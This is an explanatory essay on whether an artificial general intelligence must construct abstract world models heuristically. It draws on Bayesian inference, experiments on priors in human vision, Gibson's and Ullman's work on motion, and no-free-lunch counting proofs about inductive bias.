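# Whether heuristic construction of abstract world models is unavoidable for artificial general intelligence

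## What the claim says and what its words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and carry out a very wide range of tasks, including ones its makers never planned for. Some work in AI, cognitive science and philosophy points towards the claim that any AGI needs general models of the world but has to build them from observations that are too few or too partial to settle which model is right. On this view, an AGI has to fill the gaps with heuristic assumptions, much as human perception does, however it is designed. In ordinary usage, a heuristic is a rule of thumb that works often enough to be worth using but is not guaranteed to work.

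Small children do something similar whenever they learn a word. Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues (2011), in *How to Grow a Mind*, a review of research on human learning, point out that a typical two-year-old can use a new word such as "horse" after seeing only a few examples. Suppose the child has seen three horses of different kinds, none of them a Clydesdale. These examples fit the meanings "all horses", "all animals" and "all horses except Clydesdales" equally well. Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2011), in *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development*, add all pets, all things with fur and all running things as candidate meanings for "dog". Children rarely settle on any of these. Something other than the examples guides them, and the dispute about AGI is over what would do so in a machine.

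### AGI, world models and abstraction

Researchers do not agree on what AGI means. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require a machine to at least match a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills, which they measure with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so an educated adult is the wrong standard. Pfister, in *A Representationalist, Functionalist and Naturalistic Conception of Intelligence* (2025), starts by defining intelligence as the ability to create new skills for reaching goals under conditions not known beforehand. This definition suits the argument best, because a system that met only foreseen conditions could have a ready-made skill for each one and would never have to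 generalise.

"World model" also has several meanings. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term applied to video generators, learned simulators and several other things. Here it means an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen, including what its own actions would cause. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, require only that a network represent the current state of the world and use that representation. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives pixels from a camera. The network uses a world model if a simple function can read the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's internal activity, and the network uses that position to compute its motor commands. Accurate output alone is not enough. A program that predicted every tic-tac-toe board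 from a stored table of move sequences would not, by their definition, have a model of the game.

The floor plan is also an abstract model, meaning one that keeps a few general variables and laws and drops most of the detail. It includes the walls and the robot but leaves out the carpet. Tenenbaum and colleagues call a model abstract in two respects: it covers a class of situations beyond the one at hand, and it compactly captures the structure that produces the observations.

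### Latent variables, priors and Bayes' rule

That hidden structure usually includes latent variables, which are quantities that shape the observations without being among them. An illness behind a cough is one. To reason from the cough to the illness, a learner needs a prior, the probabilities it gives to the hypotheses before seeing the data. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities after seeing the data:

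P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, d is the data, and P(d | h), the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if h were true. The sum over all the hypotheses makes the results add up to one. Perfors and colleagues use invented figures to work through three possible explanations for why a friend, Sally, is coughing.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of a cough | Product | Posterior |
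|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 75% |
| Lung cancer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 17% |
| Heartburn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 8% |

A cough is slightly more likely with cancer than with a cold, but a cold is still the more probable explanation because colds are so much more common. If Sally has smoked heavily for forty years, and we swap the priors for cold and cancer to reflect that, the same cough makes cancer the most probable explanation, at 79%.

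The same calculation applies to the horse example. Three random draws from all the animals in the world would hardly ever all be horses, so "all animals" has a very low likelihood. "All horses except Clydesdales" has, if anything, a slightly higher likelihood than "all horses", because the set is smaller, so only its low prior probability counts against it.

### The argument in four premises

The argument has no canonical statement. Its parts come from several authors, not all of whom would accept the conclusion. Put together, they look like this:

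1. A generally intelligent system needs abstract world models.
2. The data available to it always fit many such models.
3. Choosing among those models takes assumptions that the data do not supply.
4. Such assumptions are heuristic, as they are in perception.

Therefore any AGI must construct its world models heuristically.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) argues that a system can predict the next moment from raw sensory detail, but that to plan and reason over long periods it needs abstract representations that leave out irrelevant detail. The tutorial concludes only that AGI "may" require a hierarchy of such models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) goes further and proves that an agent competent across a wide enough range of goals must have a world model encoded in its behaviour.

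The second premise is about underdetermination, which occurs when several incompatible hypotheses fit the same data equally well. The standard example from vision is the flat image on the retina, which fits many different solid scenes. Pfister's example is a falling apple, which can be explained by a gravitational force or by curved spacetime with no force. Tenenbaum and colleagues show the scale of the problem with sixteen variables, such as the presence or absence of various diseases and symptoms, which allow roughly 10^46 different networks of cause and effect. Background knowledge reduces that number. A learner who knows that causes run only from diseases to symptoms has about 10^23 networks left, and one who also knows which variables are the diseases has about 10^18.

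Still, "always" is a strong word. Physicists eventually found observations, such as the orbit of Mercury, for which Newton's theory and Einstein's make different predictions. Later data may break a tie between theories that fit today's data equally well, and the premise requires ties to last at least until the system has to act.

Premise 3 has the widest support. Tenenbaum and colleagues reason that if a mind goes beyond the data, some other source of information must make up the difference. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They argue from the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of counting proofs about learning, that any method that makes meaningful predictions begins with a bias from outside the data.

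Pfister relies on the same theorems. It holds that intelligence works on "indirect and incomplete representations of the world", and that the theorems "require assumptions to be made". These assumptions include the methods of reasoning themselves, since induction succeeds only in a world where generalising works. Each added assumption improves performance in the worlds it fits but raises the chance of meeting one it does not fit. But "assumptions" is a weaker term than "heuristics". Pfister also expects machines to need far fewer fixed interpretations than people do, and recommends giving an AGI only the most basic ones. This position supports the first three premises but fits poorly with the fourth premise's comparison to human perception.

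The comparison goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. As *Learning World Models With Hierarchical Temporal Abstractions* (2024) recounts, he took perception to be unconscious inference, in which the brain combines sensory signals with prior assumptions that the observer does not notice making. Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, come closest to applying this idea to machines. They propose to reach AGI by adding a "cognitive bias", made up of priors and search heuristics, to idealised universal learners, and perception is one of their examples. However, their proposal is about how to reach AGI in practice, and there may be other ways to do so.

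### The opposing view

Most opponents grant that something has to come from outside the data, but they reject the word "heuristic". They think a principled method could make the choice, meaning one that follows from a general criterion stated in advance and comes with a proof of how well it performs.

Solomonoff induction is the purest candidate. It predicts with a weighted mixture of all computer programs, giving shorter programs more weight, though no computer can carry out the full calculation. Ebtekar and colleagues prove, for a version that uses all the information a learner already has, that a rival method can predict better only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data. They distinguish the preference for short programs, which is supposed to be a general rule, from heuristics such as preferring low-degree polynomials when fitting a curve. They consider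 the polynomial heuristic reasonable but not general, because it fails badly on other functions that are simple in a different way, such as a staircase.

Other opponents look for conditions under which ideal data would determine the latent variables, up to stated symmetries, leaving no choice to make. Still others would state every assumption as an explicit prior and use Bayes' rule for the rest. An explicit prior is still an assumption, but other people can inspect and dispute it.

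Whether Solomonoff induction involves a heuristic depends on how one justifies its preference for simple hypotheses. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) distinguishes defending such a preference as a fundamental principle of induction from defending it as an assumption that the world is simple. Someone who takes it as a principle can say that Solomonoff induction involves no heuristic. But assuming that the world is simple is a very general guess about it, and premise 4 then starts to look right.

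### Four meanings of "heuristic"

The disagreement is partly verbal, because researchers use "heuristic" for at least four different things.

**Inductive bias** is any preference among hypotheses that the data do not dictate. The child's preference for "all horses" over "all horses except Clydesdales" is an inductive bias. Such a preference can rule out most hypotheses. Ten objects have 1,024 possible subsets, and a new word might refer to any of them. If the learner arranges the objects in a branching family tree and assumes that words name branches, Tenenbaum and colleagues' formula leaves nine. In this sense of the term, premise 4 adds nothing to premise 3, and the conclusion holds if the first three premises do. The conclusion is also fairly mild, since Solomonoff induction has an inductive bias too.

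An **approximation shortcut** is a faster calculation used in place of an ideal one that would take too long. *Analogy making as amortised model construction* (Nagy, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that people use analogy as such a shortcut, reusing structure from problems they have already solved to avoid much of the computation needed to build a model for a new one. Because the shortcut saves computing time, an unlimited computer would remove the need for it but unlimited data would not, whereas the reverse is true of inductive bias.

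"Heuristic" can mean a **piecemeal rule**, one that works on some cases and does not derive from any single general model. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an example that McCoy and colleagues found in 2019. When BERT, an early language model from Google, judged whether one sentence follows from another, it relied on whether the first contained all the words of the second. By that rule, "the dog chased the cat" implies "the cat chased the dog". Writers who use "heuristic" in this sense usually mean the opposite of a world model. In her 2025 essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses it for the patterns of pixels that a game-playing program relied on instead of a concept of a paddle or a ball. In this sense of the word, the claim nearly contradicts itself, because a system that ran wholly on piecemeal rules would lack the abstract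 models that premise 1 requires. Li and colleagues do allow for networks that combine piecemeal rules with world models.

A **training trick** is a device engineers add because it makes training work, even though no theory calls for it. Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, have depended on several. A JEPA is a neural network that learns by predicting its summary of one view of an image from its summary of another. Without safeguards, training can collapse, which means the network gives every image nearly the same summary, so every prediction succeeds but the summaries are useless. Engineers have prevented this with methods such as blocking the learning signal along one path or keeping a second, slower-changing "teacher" copy of the network. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) replaced these tricks with a single extra term in the training objective. The term pushes the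 summaries towards a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction, which they prove is the best choice when the later tasks are unknown. A large network trained this way reached 79% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with only a simple classifier added on top.

Balestriero and LeCun call their method "heuristics-free", and they have a good case if "heuristics" means training tricks. But they also explain that designers use prior knowledge of the data to choose the views, so that two views of an image share the content worth capturing. That choice is an inductive bias, so the method does need heuristics if the word includes inductive biases.

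### What "unavoidable" demands

A claim that something is unavoidable covers every possible system, including designs nobody has thought of, so observation cannot establish it. Experiments on human vision can show that one evolved perceptual system relies on assumptions, and a survey of every existing AI model could show that engineers have always relied on them too, but neither would rule out an untried alternative. A single AGI that worked without heuristics, however, would refute the claim.

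To establish it takes a proof, and the proof has to match the meaning of "heuristic" in play.

| Meaning | What would prove it unavoidable | What would refute that |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive bias | A theorem that no learner can generalise without one | A learner that generalises with no prior preference at all |
| Approximation shortcut | A theorem that the ideal calculation outruns any feasible computer on tasks an AGI must do | An exact method fast enough for those tasks |
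| Piecemeal rule | A theorem that general models alone cannot cover a wide range of tasks | An AGI whose skills all derive from general models |
| Training trick | A theorem that training fails without such devices | A training method, derived from theory, that yields an AGI |

Any such theorem holds only for the class of systems it defines. The proof in *General agents contain world models*, for instance, concerns agents with bounded regret, which fall short of a stated comparison by no more than a fixed amount. Someone who denies that an AGI must meet that condition can accept the proof and still reject the conclusion about AGI. A theorem's limits on computing matter just as much, because a shortcut that every physical machine needs may be unnecessary for an idealised machine with endless time. Heuristic construction could therefore be "unavoidable" for every AGI anyone could build, but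 not for AGI in the abstract.

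## Experiments on human vision, and how far the comparison with perception goes

Vision is the standard example of underdetermination. An oval image on the retina could come from an oval facing the viewer or from a circle tilted away, as Geisler and Kersten (2002) explain in *Illusions, perception and Bayes*. A dark patch may be dark paint or a shadow. Every image fits infinitely many combinations of shape, surface colour and light source, as Morgenstern, Murray and Harris (2011) point out in *The human visual system's assumption that light comes from above is weak*.

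Working out the image from the scene is ordinary physics, but vision has to work out the scene from the image, which makes it an inverse problem. Aapo Hyvärinen's chapter *Perception as construction of the world* illustrates the difficulty with a sum. If you know only that x + y = 10, then x and y could be 5 and 5, 7 and 3, or any of infinitely many other pairs, and hearing the sum again does not narrow them down.

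An assumption about x and y does help. Suppose both usually lie near zero, with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread. The variance of each number measures how widely it spreads. The most probable answer then divides the ten in proportion to the two variances:

x = 10 × variance of x ÷ (variance of x + variance of y)

With equal variances, the answer is 5 and 5. If x has four times the variance of y, the answer is 8 and 2. Both pairs have the same sum, so the choice between them comes entirely from the assumed variances, which are an inductive bias in the sense used here.

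### Perception as a guess

Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference in the 1860s. One of his examples was that we still see the sun sink behind a stationary horizon even though we know that the earth turns. Many psychologists rejected the idea as a contradiction because they took inference to be conscious by definition. Helmholtz had already conceded that the mental processes in perception might differ from ordinary reasoning, and insisted only that their results were alike.

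The British psychologist Richard Gregory took the idea further in *Perceptions as hypotheses* (1980), arguing that perceptions, like scientific hypotheses, go beyond the evidence and can turn out to be wrong. Hyvärinen illustrates this with a drawing of a square that seems to cover part of a disc. People see a whole disc continuing behind the square, although the drawing fits a disc with a bite taken out of it just as well. Whole discs are more common, so the guess is usually right.

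The same kind of guess can be wrong. In the Kanizsa triangle, three discs with wedges cut out sit at the corners of an empty space, and most people see the edges of a triangle where the paper is blank. Covering the discs makes the edges vanish. Viewers who know this still see the triangle when the discs are uncovered.

Examples like these fit Helmholtz's account, but they are easy to explain after the fact. A better test is to state the assumption as a prior, calculate what someone with that prior should see, and compare the result with what people report.

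### A preference for slow motion

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, modelled how people perceive moving patterns. They assumed that visual measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion. Their prior for velocity is a Gaussian centred on zero, so without any evidence the best guess is that nothing is moving.

A measurement of speed is a sum like Hyvärinen's, because it consists of the true speed plus an error. The same formula therefore divides it:

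estimated speed = measured speed × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

| Noise variance, compared with prior variance | Estimate when the measured speed is 10 |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 8 |
| Equal | 5 |
| Four times | 2 |

Speed measurements are less reliable for low-contrast patterns. The model works from differences in brightness, and halving the contrast halves those differences while the noise stays the same, which has the same effect as quadrupling the noise variance. An observer who had seen a pattern at half its measured speed would then see it at a fifth. People do see low-contrast patterns as slower, though the exact amounts differ from the model's. Weiss and colleagues mention that this may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

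Unlike Hyvärinen's sum, this problem gets easier with repeated measurements. If the errors are independent, averaging sixteen measurements cuts the noise variance to a sixteenth, and the bottom row of the table becomes the top one. More data can therefore make a prior matter less, but only when the uncertainty comes from noise. Looking longer at a still photograph of the oval, for example, will not show whether it is a tilted circle.

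The prior also explains mistakes about direction. Through a small window, a moving straight edge reveals only its motion at right angles to itself, so what is seen fits a range of velocities. When a fat rhombus moves horizontally, its sides point in clearly different directions, and only one velocity fits them all. The sides of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so their ranges almost coincide, and with some noise many velocities fit nearly as well as the true one. The slow-speed prior then favours a slower velocity, which points diagonally. People do see a thin, faint rhombus moving diagonally, but they see a fat one, or a thin one in high contrast, moving horizontally.

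Weiss and colleagues tested the prediction on three people, who each saw 100 presentations of faint rhombuses ranging from thin to fat and indicated the direction of motion with a computer mouse. The model's predictions closely matched their answers. The model had one adjustable number, the ratio of noise to the spread of the prior, and no value of it would have led the model to predict that people are more accurate about thin rhombuses than fat ones.

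Earlier explanations used separate rules. One picks the single velocity that fits all the edges, and another averages the motions at right angles to them. Neither fits all the results, so relying on them means saying that the visual system averages for thin, faint shapes and does something else for others. The Bayesian model replaced them with one calculation, and also reproduced the main patterns in six sets of published results. In one, people judged whether faint slanted lines were moving up or down and did far worse than chance. The model made the same mistake because the wrong direction was the slower one.

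This is good evidence that many apparently unrelated illusions have a common source, but weaker evidence that the source is a preference for slow speeds. Weiss and colleagues set the adjustable number by hand for each experiment and acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for their prior. Geisler and Kersten call that prior an educated guess and recommend measuring how things move in natural scenes.

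Later experiments made the difficulty worse. Rahnev and Denison's review of several decades of research, *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (2018), lists four papers that challenge the slow-speed prior. In one of them, Peter Thompson and colleagues (2006) found that lowering the contrast can make a fast pattern look faster. A prior centred on zero can only pull estimates down, so something else must cause this effect at high speeds.

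### Retraining the assumption about light

Another well-studied assumption is that light comes from above. A disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below, and most people see a bump. *Where is the light?* (2009) calls the extra information that settles such cases "heuristics (rules of thumb) or constraints", which the Bayesian framework expresses as priors. So when vision researchers call the light-from-above assumption a heuristic, they often mean an inductive bias.

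If the assumption that light comes from above is a prior learned from experience, new experience should change it. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, had people look at shaded discs with one eye and report whether each was a bump or a dent. From the answers they worked out where each person assumed the light to be, which was roughly overhead. People then touched the discs, whose shapes now matched a light source 30 degrees to one side of that position. Afterwards, the position they assumed when judging by sight alone had shifted slightly. The shift also affected how light or dark a different object looked to them, although they had not practised that task.

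In a follow-up study, *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010) used a device that pushes back on the finger so that a virtual surface feels solid. Eleven people learned the shapes by touch. Another eleven also saw them in stereoscopic depth throughout training, which gave them more information about the true shapes, yet they learned much less. A third group of ten, who had no touch and saw the depth only at intervals, learned as much as the first group.

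The researchers propose that people learn when they discover a mistake. Someone who sees a dent and then feels a bump has a reason to revise the assumption behind the first impression, while someone who sees the correct depth from the start has no mistake to discover. The training took hours, but its effect lasted for days even though the participants had gone back to ordinary lighting, which suggests that they had learned a rule specific to the laboratory. Perceptual assumptions can therefore change, though the change may be slow and tied to one setting.

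It is less clear that people have a single model of the light. The 2004 result suggests that judgements of shape and lightness share an assumption, because training one affected the other. But in *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* (2021), Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa gave the same people both tasks and found that participants assumed the light came from well to the left when judging shape and from almost directly overhead when judging lightness. *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* (2007) reports that training changed the light assumption when people judged shapes but not when they searched for one shape among others. These results fit several task-specific assumptions better than one general model of lighting.

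Most images contain clues to the lighting, such as shadows, and *The perception of shape from shading in a new light* (2014) cites the work of Morgenstern and colleagues as showing that these clues affect what people see more than the assumption that light comes from above. The assumption matters most when a researcher has removed nearly all the other clues from the picture.

### Near-optimal inference or a bag of tricks

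These experiments are consistent with two accounts of human vision. On one account, vision is close to the best possible inference from noisy data. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran argued instead that it is a "bag of tricks", a collection of shortcuts that evolution kept because they worked well enough.

Experiments on combining the senses support the first account. An ideal observer who sees and touches an object should weight each sense's estimate in inverse proportion to its variance. If touch has four times the variance of sight, sight should get 80% of the weight and touch 20%. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks found in 2002 that people who judged the height of a block by sight and touch followed this rule closely. Many later experiments with other pairs of cues had similar results.

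Rahnev and Denison collect the evidence on the other side, finding departures from the ideal in eight kinds of perceptual task, including combining the senses. Some of these departures disappear when researchers average over people. In one experiment that Rahnev and Denison reanalysed, 17 people judged over four days whether a striped pattern tilted left or right, with 480 judgements a day. An ideal observer would have had no preference for either answer, but 57 of the 68 sessions showed a clear one. If some people favour left and others favour right, their preferences can cancel out in the group average.

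Some illusions go against what a prior should produce. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier. People expect small things to be lighter, so a prior should make it feel lighter instead. A theory that treats all perception as inference from sensible priors needs a more complicated explanation for this case.

Claims of optimality also have a logical problem. As Rahnev and Denison note, a theorem in statistics implies that, given the likelihoods and the penalties for errors, any decision rule is the best one under some prior. In the speed example, someone who halved every measured speed, with no idea of probability, would match an ideal observer whose prior variance equals the noise variance. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to change the contrast, because the ideal observer's estimate would then shift while the other person would go on halving.

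A researcher who is free to choose the prior can describe almost any shortcut as optimal inference. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the prior separately, or by using one prior to predict behaviour in many conditions. Weiss and colleagues took the second approach to some extent. Rahnev and Denison would test each part of a proposed model instead of asking whether behaviour is optimal.

A shortcut can also do nearly as well as the ideal strategy. In *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, Zhang and Geisler (2025) had four people look for a small striped target that might appear at any of 19 places in a noisy display, or not at all. Each display lasted a quarter of a second. People were right 84% of the time when they knew where the target might be. When they had to search all 19 places, they were right 70% of the time, slightly better than the calculated optimum.

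The ideal searcher must know how well it can see the target at each of the 19 places and how likely the target is to be there. Zhang and Geisler think it implausible that people learn all this, especially since visibility changes with every glance in natural scenes. In simulations, they replaced the ideal rule with one that treats every place as equally visible, and accuracy hardly fell. People did better than the calculated "optimum", which they attribute to noise being shared between places, when the calculation had assumed it was independent.

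This approximation shortcut loses little accuracy here but more in other tasks. *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets* (2012) found that people did not choose where to look next as an ideal planner would. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) ran four experiments in which people chose among several answers, and concluded that most of the sensory information never reached the decision.

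A system could also follow Bayes' rule in principle and still perform badly because its calculations are imprecise. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) separates errors caused by imprecise calculation from errors caused by the wrong strategy, and points out that many earlier experiments could not distinguish the two.

Justin Gardner's review *Optimality and heuristics in perceptual neuroscience* (2019) reconciles much of this by treating optimal inference as what perception has to achieve and heuristics as how the brain approximates it. On that reading both camps can be right, because they often use "heuristic" to mean different things. The slow-speed prior is an inductive bias, and even an ideal observer needs some prior, whereas an ideal observer with enough computing power could do without the equal-visibility rule.

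### Gibson's objection

All these experiments restrict what people can see, using faint patterns, brief displays, one eye or a fixed head. The American psychologist James Gibson thought that such restrictions create the problem the experiments are meant to study. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he argued that an animal moving through ordinary surroundings receives enough information in the changing light to specify what is there, so it has no gaps to fill by inference.

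This is a serious objection to the argument's second premise, that the data always fit many models. Walking around the oval would soon show whether it is a tilted circle. But is the movement alone enough, or does the walker still have to assume something?

In *The Interpretation of Visual Motion* (1979), the computer scientist Shimon Ullman proved that three distinct views of four points on a rigid object determine the points' arrangement in space, up to a mirror image in depth. His structure-from-motion theorem assumes that the four points don't all lie in one plane and that the object is far enough away for perspective to be negligible.

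Assuming that the object is rigid leaves fewer unknowns than equations. If one point serves as a reference, the first view gives the horizontal and vertical positions of the other three relative to it and leaves their three depths unknown. Relative to that point, a rigid object can only turn between views, and three numbers describe each turn, so the two later views add six unknowns, for a total of nine. Those views also supply two coordinates for each of the three points, which makes twelve equations. There is therefore enough information to work with, but the count does not prove that the solution is unique. Ullman proved that separately.

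Without the assumption that the object is rigid, the points may move relative to one another, so each view adds three unknown depths that the earlier views do not constrain. Three views leave nine unknown depths and a hundred views leave three hundred, so more views do not help to recover them.

The viewer can partly check the assumption of rigidity. Because there are more equations than unknowns, points that move independently will almost never fit a rigid object by chance. But the check is imperfect. Ullman showed people dots on a flat screen, moving as though they lay on two rotating cylinders, and people saw the cylinders even though the dots were sliding past each other in a plane.

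Gibson was therefore right that movement removes much ambiguity. It lets a viewer replace many particular assumptions about shape with one general assumption, that objects are rigid. The theorem is also an early example of the kind of result that opponents of the heuristic view rely on, in which ideal data determine the latent variables if stated conditions hold. However, the data cannot fully show whether those conditions hold.

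A follower of Gibson could reply that rigidity is a fact about the world animals live in, so they need not assume it. That is reasonable for an animal that stays in the surroundings to which it is adapted. The reply works less well for an AGI, which has to cope with conditions its makers did not foresee and may meet objects that bend, melt or exist only on a screen.

### How far the comparison goes

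The first reason to extend these findings to AGI is that the inverse problem is a property of images, so any machine that has to see would face it. Artificial networks can also arrive at some of the brain's solutions. Hyvärinen describes networks that learn from small, unlabeled patches of photographs and almost always come to detect short edges and bars, much as cells in an early visual area of the brain do. The resulting errors may be similar too. Hyvärinen attributes the Kanizsa triangle to the rarity of discs with missing wedges in nature, and compares it with the failures of networks given images from a different source than the one they trained on.

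The comparison with perception is weaker for abstract models, partly because experiments can test them. People still see the Kanizsa triangle after learning that it is not there, and Rahnev and Denison cite evidence that illusions can last through thousands of viewings. But physicists replaced Newton's theory of gravity once they had reason to. An AGI that stored its models in a form it could examine might revise them as deliberately, without the hours of touching that the light experiments required.

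This would let an AGI recover from bad assumptions, but it would still need assumptions to decide which hypotheses to test and how far to generalise from the results. It would also have to act before it had finished all the tests.

Abstract models are also easier to share. In 2015, some viewers saw a photographed dress as white and gold, while others saw it as blue and black. Murray and Adams (2019), in a review of research on lighting, report that the difference may come from unnoticed assumptions about the colour of the light. Viewers could compare what they saw, but they could not inspect the assumptions behind it. A scientist who publishes a model can state its assumptions, and an AGI could do the same, at least for the parts of its models that it can put into words or equations. Those assumptions would no longer be hidden, as Helmholtz thought the assumptions behind perception typically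 are.

Evolution is another reason for caution. Wayne Hershberger (1970) raised chicks in cages lit from below, and they still behaved as if light came from above, so the assumption seems to be inborn in that species. Researchers disagree about whether it is inborn in people. *The perception of shape from shading in a new light* describes research suggesting that chimpanzees assume light comes from the side. Geisler and Kersten add that natural selection can produce a design that is better than similar ones but not the best possible. The particular assumptions of human vision are partly accidents of history, and a machine need not share them, though evolution also had to start with some bias.

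Natural selection also rewards survival, which does not always require accuracy. Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, found that people adjust how they encode what they see to suit the rewards on offer, even when this makes them less accurate. Artificial networks with limited capacity did the same when the researchers trained them on the same task. The distortion seems to come from pursuing a goal with limited resources, which an AGI might well have to do.

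The comparison is weakest for the construction of new models, which is the part most important to the argument about AGI. In most of these experiments, the observer already has a model and has to fill in its values. Observers in the motion experiments estimate a velocity, but their model already includes the idea that objects have velocities. In the light experiments, people adjust the direction of a light source that they already assume exists. Gregory noted that a perception is about a particular object seen from a particular place, whereas a scientific hypothesis is general. Coming up with a new general law involves choosing which variables to include, from a range of possibilities far larger than the range of speeds or lighting directions. If anything, this leaves more room for inductive bias than vision does, but experiments on vision do not measure how much.

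## Counting proofs that no learner generalises without assumptions

A proof can show that every possible learner needs an inductive bias, which experiments on people cannot. The reasoning behind the simplest proofs goes back to a 1748 chapter by the philosopher David Hume, *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*. He asked why anyone should expect the next piece of bread to nourish them just because earlier pieces did.

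Logic alone cannot supply the reason, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change and bread will stop nourishing us. Experience cannot supply it either, because someone who argues that predictions from the past will keep working because they have worked so far is making another prediction from the past. Hume concluded that people expect the future to resemble the past out of habit. In a passage that Henderson quotes in *The Problem of Induction*, Hume calls the resulting belief as unavoidable as feeling love for someone who has been kind to us. But this is a claim about human psychology, and a machine need not have the same habits.

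In the twentieth century the American philosopher Nelson Goodman added that the past contains too many patterns for habit to follow them all. He invented the word "grue" for an emerald that is either green and observed before a certain date, say 1 January 2036, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second statement implies that emeralds first observed from that date on will be blue.

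"Grue" sounds contrived because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". So even if we knew for certain that past patterns continue, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, we would not know which patterns to extrapolate.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell brought the problem into machine learning in 1980. His definition of "bias", which Gordon and desJardins quote, is essentially that of inductive bias. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, then proved that, loosely speaking, for any two learning methods, each predicts unseen cases better than the other in equally many possible worlds. This is the best known of the no-free-lunch theorems.

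### The proof, and an example with 19 numbers

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a simpler version by counting. A function assigns one of k possible outputs to each of n possible inputs. Suppose a learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs. Any function that fits the data must match those m outputs, but it can give any of the k outputs to each of the remaining n − m inputs. So the number of functions that fit is

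k^(n − m)

If we fix the output for one unseen input, the outputs for the other unseen inputs can still take any of the k values, which leaves k^(n − m − 1) functions that fit the data. This number is the same whichever output we fix, so each possible prediction for that input is correct for exactly one in k of the functions that fit the data.

In their example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit these three observations. About 15 quintillion of them (19^15) send 0 to 0, and the same number send 0 to each of the other outputs.

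Most people would guess 0, because they see the pattern f1(x) = x. A rival function fits just as well:

f2(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The arithmetic is modulo 19, so 0 comes after 18, much as 1 comes after 12 on a clock. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f2 agrees with f1 at all three. At 0 the product is −352, which is 9 modulo 19, so f2 sends 0 to 9.

### Why choosing the smaller class does not help

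A statistician might object that f2, a cubic, belongs to a very flexible family. There are 130,321 formulas that are cubics or simpler (19 choices for each of four coefficients), so it is no surprise that some pass through three points. There are only 361 straight lines, so it is more impressive that one of them does. The objection draws on a sound result in learning theory. A function that fits the sample will probably do about as well on new cases if it comes from a small class of candidates, but one from a large class may overfit, meaning that it fits the sample and then fails on new cases.

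But f2 also belongs to a small class. Ebtekar and colleagues fix its first two terms and let the rest vary, which gives the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. For each number c from 0 to 18, multiplying the product in f2 by c also gives a function that fits all three observations and belongs to its own class of 361.

| c | Fixed terms of the class | Prediction for 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (straight lines) | 0 |
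| 1 | x³ − 4x² | 9 |
| 2 | 2x³ − 8x² | 18 |
| 3 | 3x³ − 12x² | 8 |

Continuing the table to c = 18 gives 19 classes of equal size. Each contains exactly one function that fits the data, and these 19 functions all give different predictions for 0. A preference for small classes therefore does not eliminate any of the 19 answers.

Although we built the classes below the first row after seeing the data, a learner could have picked one of them beforehand, and the guarantee against overfitting would then have covered it. If the true function were f2, that learner would do well, while a learner who had picked straight lines would underfit because no line would fit. Learning theory gives a reason to pick a small class but no reason to pick a particular one. People choose straight lines because they already expect the true function to be something like one.

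### Learning the assumptions from experience

An AGI could test its abstract models, as scientists do. Each test eliminates wrong functions but adds only one input to those already seen. If the learner looks up the output for a fourth number, one in 19 of the remaining functions will match it, and those functions will still be split evenly over every possible output for a fifth. A learner could avoid assumptions by looking up all 19 numbers, but then it would have nothing left to predict.

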